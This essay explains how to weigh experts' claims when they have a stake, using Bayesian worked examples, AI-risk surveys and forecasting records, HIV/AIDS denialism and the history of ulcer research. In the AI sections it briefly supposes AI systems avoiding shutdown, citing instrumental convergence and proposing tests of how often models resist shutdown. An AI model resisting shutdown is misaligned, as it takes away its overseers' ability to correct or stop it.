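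In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a Boston University group that includes the philosopher Joshua May, argue that readers should discount hype about AI from company leaders, who stand to gain enormously if people believe it. They add that writers, artists and academics accept weak arguments against AI, such as exaggerated claims about its water use, because it threatens their livelihoods and status. They also say that pointing out a motive doesn't refute an argument, and they spend most of the essay on the arguments themselves.

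Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with the ideas behind that concern. One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to adopt some of the same strategies, such as avoiding shutdown. It is central to the argument that AI is dangerous, but 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

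| Average agreement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AI that outperforms the best human scientists is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

These results fit Krueger's account slightly better than Russell's. People who worry about a danger read about it, so concern may produce familiarity rather than the reverse. Avoiding the literature could also be a way of protecting the field. Industry staff presumably have the most to lose from regulation, but they were only slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated. The sample included just 18 of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

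The sample was also small and lopsided. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme where Field did the work. The most concerned participants knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could accuse them of ignorance in turn. And 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most were not hostile to the subject.

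### The record of AI forecasts

If loyalty makes AI researchers play down what their technology could become, their past forecasts of its progress should have been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
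| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

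Every forecast in the table underestimated AI progress, and the largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

This supports Russell less strongly than it seems to on its own, because Todd reports that other groups also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better, but they too expected progress to be slower than it was. Superforecasters and the public have no AI laboratory to defend, so loyalty to the field can't explain their error, and it can't explain all of the experts' error either.

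Loyalty could still explain part of the experts' error. Experts know more than outsiders, which should make their forecasts more accurate. Suppose outsiders' forecasts for some test were 30 points too low and experts' were 20 points too low. If the experts' knowledge alone would have reduced their error to 15 points, loyalty might account for the other 5. Nobody knows what unbiased experts would have predicted, so comparing experts with outsiders doesn't rule this out.

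Todd's account of his own mistakes offers a simpler explanation. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether this would last. He often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one, and the new one continued. Anyone who did the same would have guessed too low on most questions, so the five rows of the table are closer to one error than to five separate ones. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had argued in 2025 that very powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But he included his own failures, such as his forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of that kind by the end of 2027.

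Earlier forecasts erred less consistently in one direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back in 2023 at a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts, whose forecasts were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%, but that the forecast for a test of computer hacking was 20 points too low. A lasting loyalty should have pushed experts' forecasts the same way in 2016 as in 2025. The change is more consistent with surprise at the pace of progress.

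Company leaders were the only group in Todd's review who mostly overestimated progress, as one would expect if they were hyping AI, but they did so only slightly. Todd reckons that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen. In 2025, predictions by experts on a large forecasting panel mostly fell "far short" of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). A reader who ignored the leaders because they had a stake, and trusted the superforecasters because they had none, would have been further from the truth about progress so far.

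### Capability is not danger

These forecasts were about how soon AI would advance, whereas Russell and Krueger were arguing about whether it would be dangerous. A researcher can expect superhuman AI in 2028 and still think it will be easy to control. The forecasting record bears directly on only one reason for dismissing the danger, which is that such systems are too far away to matter. In Field's survey, 42% of the experts agreed with that, and they now have less reason to. In the same survey, 35% agreed that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, but scores on mathematics tests can't show whether that is true.

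A catastrophe that may happen once, or never, provides no series of forecasting errors to average. Researchers on both sides could instead forecast smaller events whose likelihood depends on which side is right, such as how often a new model will resist shutdown in a standard test, or whether a particular safeguard will withstand a year of attempts to break it. If AI researchers repeatedly expected fewer failures than occurred, and equally knowledgeable people outside the field did not, that would be the kind of evidence Russell's charge now lacks.

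## How much to discount, and when the charge of bias fails

A reader who has found that an expert has a stake, or even a habit of erring in one direction, still has to decide how much to trust the expert's next statement. Ignoring it usually goes too far, and believing the opposite is nearly always a mistake.

### What a denial is worth

Suppose a reader gives an unwelcome hypothesis a 30% chance, and an expert then denies it. The likelihood ratio of her denial determines how far the reader should lower that estimate.

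A candid expert might deny a claim against her field 95% of the time when it is false and 20% of the time when it is true, since candid people also make mistakes. Her denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, so it lowers the probability that the claim is true from 30% to about 8%. An expert committed to protecting her field might deny the claim 99.5% of the time when it is false and 80% of the time when it is true. Her denial has a likelihood ratio of about 0.80, so it lowers the probability only to about 26%.

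| Expert | Denies it if true | Denies it if false | Probability after a denial | Probability after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 20% | 95% | 8% | 87% |
| Committed | 80% | 99.5% | 26% | 94% |
| Equally likely to be either | 50% | 97% | 18% | 89% |
| Would deny it whatever the truth | 100% | 100% | 30% | – |

Discounting an expert's denial moves the reader back towards the prior, but gives no support to the hypothesis she rejected. Even total distrust leaves the reader at 30%, where they started. If virologists would deny a laboratory leak whether or not one had happened, their denial is no evidence either way. People often make the mistake of treating this bias as a reason to think there probably was a leak.

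An expert's denial can raise the probability of a hypothesis only if the expert is more likely to deny it when it is true than when it is false. This could happen if, for example, a company ignored baseless rumours and hurried to deny accurate ones. But anyone who makes this argument needs evidence about how the company has behaved before.

The reader also has to justify the prior. If the 30% came from a documentary by the field's critics, the reader should discount the documentary too. Many hypotheses that experts reject should have a prior nearer 1%, and a reader who disregards everything the experts have said about one of them should still give it a probability of only about 1%.

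These percentages are guesses, and the most important is how often the expert would deny a true hypothesis. If the committed expert would do so 60% of the time instead of 80%, her denial would lower the probability to about 20%. At the original 80%, denials from five committed experts who judged separately would lower the probability to about 13%, but if all five feared the same funder, their denials might leave it close to 26%.

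### Admissions that cost the speaker something

The committed expert's admission raises the probability more than the candid expert's does, to about 94%. The committed expert would admit a true hypothesis only 20% of the time, but she would admit a false one 0.5% of the time, so her admission has a likelihood ratio of 40. The candid expert would admit a true hypothesis 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, for a ratio of 16. American courts use similar reasoning. They normally exclude second-hand statements, but allow some that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true.

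This weight depends almost entirely on the 0.5% figure. If the expert would admit the hypothesis 5% of the time when it is false, the ratio falls to 4 and the probability rises only to 63%. She might do so because she has quarrelled with her colleagues or has a book to sell. A reader should therefore check that the admission went against her interests.

It can be hard to tell whether a change of mind went against a person's interest. Joshua May, in *Confessions of a Motivated Reasoner*, gives the example of George Wallace, the segregationist governor of Alabama who later renounced his racist policies. May writes that this did serious damage to Wallace's friendships and political prospects. But Wallace won the governorship again in 1982 with the help of many Black voters, so his change of heart was not entirely against his interest.

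A remark such as "we can't rule it out" is barely an admission, because a careful scientist would say it whether the hypothesis was true or false, and she risks little by saying it. The same test applies to concessions by a field's critics and by its members. If someone who has argued for years that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak grants that a new finding favours a market origin, that is better evidence than the same comment from a virologist who always held that view.

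### When a speaker's motive matters

Judging a claim by its source instead of its merits is called the genetic fallacy. If a virologist argues that a genome lacks a sequence that genetic engineers usually leave behind, others can examine the genome, and her grants have no bearing on whether the sequence is there. But if she says that she knows the laboratory's staff and they would never hide an accident, the reader has only her word, so her friendship with them matters as much as a witness's friendship with the accused.

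Most expert commentary falls between these cases. A reader may be able to check each study an expert cites, but not know which studies she left out. Her motive is a good reason to look for omissions, though it doesn't show that there are any.

Motivated critics are often right. Around 2010, May examined experiments that seemed to show that emotion strongly shapes moral judgement. In one, the researchers released a foul smell near some participants, who reportedly judged other people's behaviour more harshly. May wanted such studies to be wrong because he believes that morality depends on reason, and he hoped to make his name by exposing his opponents' mistakes. He found serious flaws, and a later meta-analysis suggested that the published results owed much to a preference for provocative findings. An opponent who dismissed May's criticisms because of his motives would have missed those flaws.

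People also commit the fallacy in reverse, when they treat a field's bad motives as support for its critics. Lataster and Parry (2025), in *Amid Growing Evidence of Conflicts of Interest and Obdurate Groupthink*, accuse medical journals of suppressing contrarian ideas. They point out that drug companies pay some journal editors and peer reviewers, and they compare today's dissenters with Semmelweis. The payments are a good reason to want independent access to trial data, because readers have to take much about a drug trial on trust, but the payments aren't evidence for any particular contrarian idea. Lataster has published papers arguing that scientists exaggerated the safety and effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines, so he would benefit if journals welcomed such work, but that doesn't show that he is wrong.

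### Most rejected ideas are wrong

The comparison with Semmelweis is also weak because he is famous for having been right. Suppose a field has rejected 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 (5%) are true. Its members were hostile to 80% of the true ones, because those threatened them most, but to only 40% of the false ones. That makes 40 true hypotheses and 380 false ones that met with hostility. If a reader learns only that a rejected hypothesis met with hostility, the probability that it is true rises from 5% to 40/420, or about 10%.

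In this example, hostility therefore doubles the odds that the hypothesis is true, but the hypothesis is still very probably false. Reaching even odds would take more than four independent signs of the same strength. Popular histories make hostility seem like stronger evidence than it is because they describe the 40 and leave out the 380.

Nobody has measured these rates, and the example may be too generous to dissenters, because scientists also lose patience with people who keep repeating bad arguments. If scientists were hostile to 60% of false hypotheses and 40% of true ones, hostility would lower the probability to about 3%.

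### HIV and AIDS

Peter Duesberg was wrong about HIV, though he could document nearly everything that people cite as evidence of a biased field. He was a virologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a member of the National Academy of Sciences. He had discovered the first cancer-related gene in 1970. His 1987 review, *Retroviruses as carcinogens and pathogens*, is mostly about whether retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, cause cancer. But he also concluded that HIV was not sufficient to cause AIDS and that there was no good evidence it was necessary, as Smith (2024) recounts in *HIV Denial in the COVID Era*. He called the virus "a pussycat", according to Gulf Today's *Farewell to Duesberg, a godfather of scientific disinformation* (2026).

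Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, examined Duesberg's case in The New York Review of Books in 1996. Duesberg argued that an infectious disease should affect both sexes equally and appear within months, and that patients should be full of active virus. In the United States and Europe, however, AIDS mostly affected men and took about ten years to develop, and researchers had trouble isolating HIV from patients. Duesberg concluded that HIV was harmless and did not cause AIDS. He attributed AIDS in rich countries to long-term use of recreational drugs, particularly the inhaled nitrites called "poppers", and to AZT, the first drug for treating HIV. He considered AIDS in Africa a new name for old diseases such as tuberculosis.

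Some of these were reasonable questions in 1987. The best summary of the answers is NIAID's *The Evidence That HIV Causes AIDS* (1994, updated until 2003). HIV first spread in America among gay men and people who injected drugs, most of whom were men, whereas in Africa AIDS was at least as common in women. Related viruses in animals also cause disease slowly. Better laboratory methods later found HIV in almost every AIDS patient.

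The strongest evidence came from people who had similar lives or medical histories but differed in whether they had HIV.

| Group | With HIV | Without HIV |
|---|---|---|
| 715 gay men in Vancouver, followed for a median of 8.6 years | 136 of 365 developed AIDS | None of 350 did, despite considerable use of poppers |
| People with severe haemophilia in Britain | Yearly deaths reached 81 per 1,000 in 1991–92 | Yearly deaths stayed at 8 per 1,000 |
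| Babies of HIV-positive mothers in New York, about half of whom injected drugs | 22 of 84 died | 1 of 248 died, from child abuse |

Duesberg could have replied that the HIV-positive men in Vancouver took more drugs. If drugs, not HIV, caused AIDS, and heavier use put these men at ten times the risk of the HIV-negative men, the chance that all 136 cases would fall among them would be about 4 in a million.

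The people with haemophilia had caught HIV from contaminated clotting factor, so sceptics suggested that the clotting factor itself had harmed them. British researchers matched 17 HIV-positive patients with 17 HIV-negative patients who had used similar amounts of clotting factor. Nine patients developed AIDS-related illnesses, and all nine had HIV. In 52 European clinics, new AIDS-related illnesses among people with HIV fell from 30.7 per 100 patient-years in 1994 to 2.5 in 1998, as combinations of antiviral drugs came into use. If these drugs caused AIDS, the rate should have risen.

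NIAID had a large stake in the answer because it had funded much of the research on HIV. But readers don't have to take its word for it, since the fact sheet cites published studies by researchers in several countries who used different methods and studied different groups of people.

The field did treat Duesberg badly. According to Horton, the NIH declined to renew his main cancer grant, and funders turned down six more cancer proposals in 1993 and 1994. They also rejected three applications to test whether nitrites cause AIDS, although the editor of *Science* had written in support of two of them. *Nature* refused to let him reply to a paper that contradicted him. Companies also stood to lose. When early reports suggested that AZT helped people who did not yet have symptoms, its maker's share price rose by 33%. A large Anglo-French trial later found no benefit from early treatment, and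 the company's representatives refused to endorse the report.

Duesberg was therefore right that some claims for AZT were inflated, but this didn't show that AZT caused AIDS, and most people with AIDS had never taken it. Nor did HIV researchers oppose him on everything. Robert Gallo, one of HIV's discoverers, supported Duesberg's nitrite proposal provided he submitted enough detail, and in 1995 another HIV researcher, Simon Wain-Hobson, conceded a point Duesberg had made in 1987 about how the virus affects cells. Kalichman (2015), in *Commentary on "Questioning the HIV–AIDS Hypothesis"*, notes that reputable journals have occasionally published articles denying the role of HIV, though editors often corrected or retracted them.

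Duesberg did not hold both sides to the same standard. Horton pointed out that Duesberg insisted population surveys of disease could never prove that HIV caused AIDS, then relied on surveys of drug use among gay men to argue that drugs caused it. Horton still thought someone should have funded the nitrite study. This was defensible, because a cheap test of an unlikely idea can be worth the money, but the Vancouver researchers had by then tested Duesberg's broader claim without his involvement.

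### What the mistake cost South Africa

In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa announced that AZT was dangerous and that his government would not provide it. He then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and in May 2000 he invited Duesberg and other dissenters to debate the question with mainstream scientists. More than 5,000 scientists and physicians signed a declaration that HIV was the cause. According to the Harvard School of Public Health, Mbeki said the drugs were a Western attempt to weaken his country.

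Even if he had been right about Western motives, that would not have made the drugs ineffective. The charge also fit nevirapine poorly. The drug helps prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies, and the government restricted its use even though it was supplied free.

In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (2008), Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues estimated how many AIDS deaths from 2000 to 2005 were due to government policy. For each year, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the difference between the share of patients who could feasibly have received treatment and the share who did. In 2005, for example, 320,000 people died of AIDS. They thought that South Africa could have treated 50% of those in need, but it treated 23%, so they attributed 27% of the deaths, or 86,400, to government policy. The total for the six years was about 334,000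 deaths, with an average of 6.7 years of life lost per death. By a similar method, they estimated that 35,000 babies were born with HIV infections that could have been prevented.

The total depends on how many patients the programme could have treated. If it could have reached only 40% of them by 2005, the estimate falls to 226,800 deaths, and at 70% it rises to 503,300. Neighbouring Botswana reached 85% and Namibia 71%, so assuming 50% seems cautious, although South Africa had far more patients to treat. Nicoli Nattrass avoided comparisons between countries by using the Western Cape, a South African province that defied the national policy. According to AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*, she estimated that treatment and prevention at the province's rate would have averted 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007.

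HIV denial has persisted despite this evidence. Smith quotes a 2021 book in which Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wrote that a "disturbing number of virologists quietly doubt" that HIV is the sole cause of AIDS. Scientists in a field can hide their doubts, but a claim like this carries little weight unless someone has counted the doubters. As US health secretary in 2025, Kennedy said that AZT had killed more people than AIDS. The physician Paul Sax rebutted this claim in *No, AZT Didn't Kill More People than AIDS* (2025).

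### Did doctors suppress the cause of ulcers?

Dissenters' preferred example is stomach ulcers. Doctors blamed stress and excess acid until two Australians, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, found that a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* causes most ulcers. In the usual version of the story, the profession refused to listen until Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and made himself ill. The medical elite "didn't want to hear otherwise", according to Discover's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*.

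Marshall was frustrated by the response to his work, but the work wasn't suppressed. Good Morning America (2009) reports that he and Warren published their findings in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, in 1983 and 1984, before he drank the bacteria. Drinking them gave him gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, rather than an ulcer. This supported the theory but didn't prove that the bacteria caused ulcers.

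Doctors also had good evidence for the acid theory. The physician Kimball Atwood points out on the blog Science-Based Medicine that drugs which reduced or neutralised acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. Ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the drugs, which suggested another cause, but doctors didn't know what it was. The bacterium was also hard to grow. Warren and Marshall's laboratory gave up on each of its first 34 attempts after two days, and succeeded with the 35th only because the staff left it alone over a five-day Easter holiday.

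In another part of the story, the authority of Eddy Palmer, an eminent gastroenterologist, supposedly ended support for the bacterial theory for a generation after his large mid-twentieth-century study found no bacteria in the human stomach. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed papers from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the theory.

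An NIH panel recommended antibiotics for ulcers in 1994, ten years after Marshall and Warren proposed their theory that bacteria cause ulcers. That was a long wait for patients with a curable disease, and companies that sold acid-reducing drugs had reason to prefer a treatment that people had to keep taking. But part of the delay was necessary, because researchers had to find combinations of antibiotics that worked and then wait to see whether the ulcers returned.

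John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, has a better claim to have been suppressed. From 1958 he treated ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics, and he eventually claimed nearly perfect results in 30,000 patients. An American medical journal rejected his paper. In 1967 he asked the Greek health minister for a trial comparing his treatment with the usual one, with 50 patients in each group, but the authorities refused. The Athens Medical Association fined him the following year. He died in 1980, shortly before Marshall and Warren showed that he had probably been right.

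At the time, it would have been hard to tell Lykoudis from a quack. He never identified a bacterium, he relied on his patients' testimony, and he said the same pill cured colitis. Lykoudis and Duesberg both faced a hostile profession that rejected their theories, and the authorities turned down both men's requests for a test. A reader who knew only how their colleagues had treated them could not have guessed which was right. Marshall and Warren succeeded because they had a bacterium that other laboratories could grow and try to kill.

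### An order of checks

Before investigating an expert's bias, a reader should work out whether it could change a decision. In the opening example, the hypothesis has a probability of 8% if the expert is candid and 30% if her denial is worthless. If closing laboratories makes sense only above 80%, her bias doesn't affect that decision, and the reader can stop. But it could affect a decision about extra inspections if those make sense above 20%, and then the checks are worth doing in this order.

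| Check | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can you, or someone without a stake, check her argument? | Judge the argument and stop | You are relying on her word, so carry on |
| Would she lose little if the hypothesis were true? | Treat her as candid and stop | Bias is possible, but you have no evidence of it yet |
| Did the experts who agree with her judge independently? | Count each of them separately | Count the separate analyses, not the names |
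| Does she say the same in private? | She probably believes it, though her belief may be biased | Use her private estimate instead |
| Does she hold both sides to one standard? | Give her denial close to full weight | Correct the objections she applied unevenly, then reweigh the evidence |
| Have her past errors gone in both directions? | You have no reason to adjust her estimates | Adjust them, if there are enough errors to judge by and people without a stake did not make the same ones |

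Few readers will be able to complete every check in the table, because private messages and long records of forecasts are rare. A reader can stop once the remaining checks could not change the decision. A reader can also stop when the next check depends on records that nobody will release, and keep the range of 8% to 30%. The reader then has to decide about the inspections without knowing whether the true figure is above or below 20%.
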